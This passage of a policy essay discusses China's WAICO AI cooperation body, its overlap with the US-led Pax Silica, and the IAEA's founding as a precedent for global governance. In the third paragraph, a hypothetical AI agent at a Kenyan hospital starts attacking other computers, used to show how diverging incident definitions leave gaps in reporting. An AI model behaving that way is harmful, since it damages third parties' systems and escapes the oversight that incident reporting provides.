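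The West stayed out of WAICO, as critics at the July seminar said, but ten African countries were among the original signatories, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. SESEC also points out that most of them have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese standards.

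Participants at the seminar feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together deepen the split between an American camp and a Chinese one. But membership does not divide cleanly between the camps. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the network of safety institutes. In October China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, although the EU was already in Pax Silica. Many governments seem to want both American chips and Chinese models.

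Countries that would rather not choose between the American and Chinese groups may have to if the two adopt different technical standards. Suppose a Kenyan hospital uses an AI agent built on a Chinese model and an American cloud service, and the agent starts attacking other computers. If the Americans and Chinese define an incident differently, the cloud company might have to report the attack while the model's developer does not. Kenya would then lack a complete account of what happened, despite its good relations with both groups. A shared US–China definition would help Kenya, even if Kenya had no vote on it.

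A small group of states can help design a global body if it includes its rivals early enough. Edelman heard people at a UN conference in Geneva ask for an AI version of the IAEA, which he thinks would be hard to achieve. Eight countries, all friendly to the United States, wrote the first draft of the IAEA's founding statute. In 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and the twelve revised the draft. A conference of 81 countries approved the result that October.

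Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports. The Trump administration is unlikely to accept because it objects to new global structures for governing AI, and it has not invited China to join Pax Silica.
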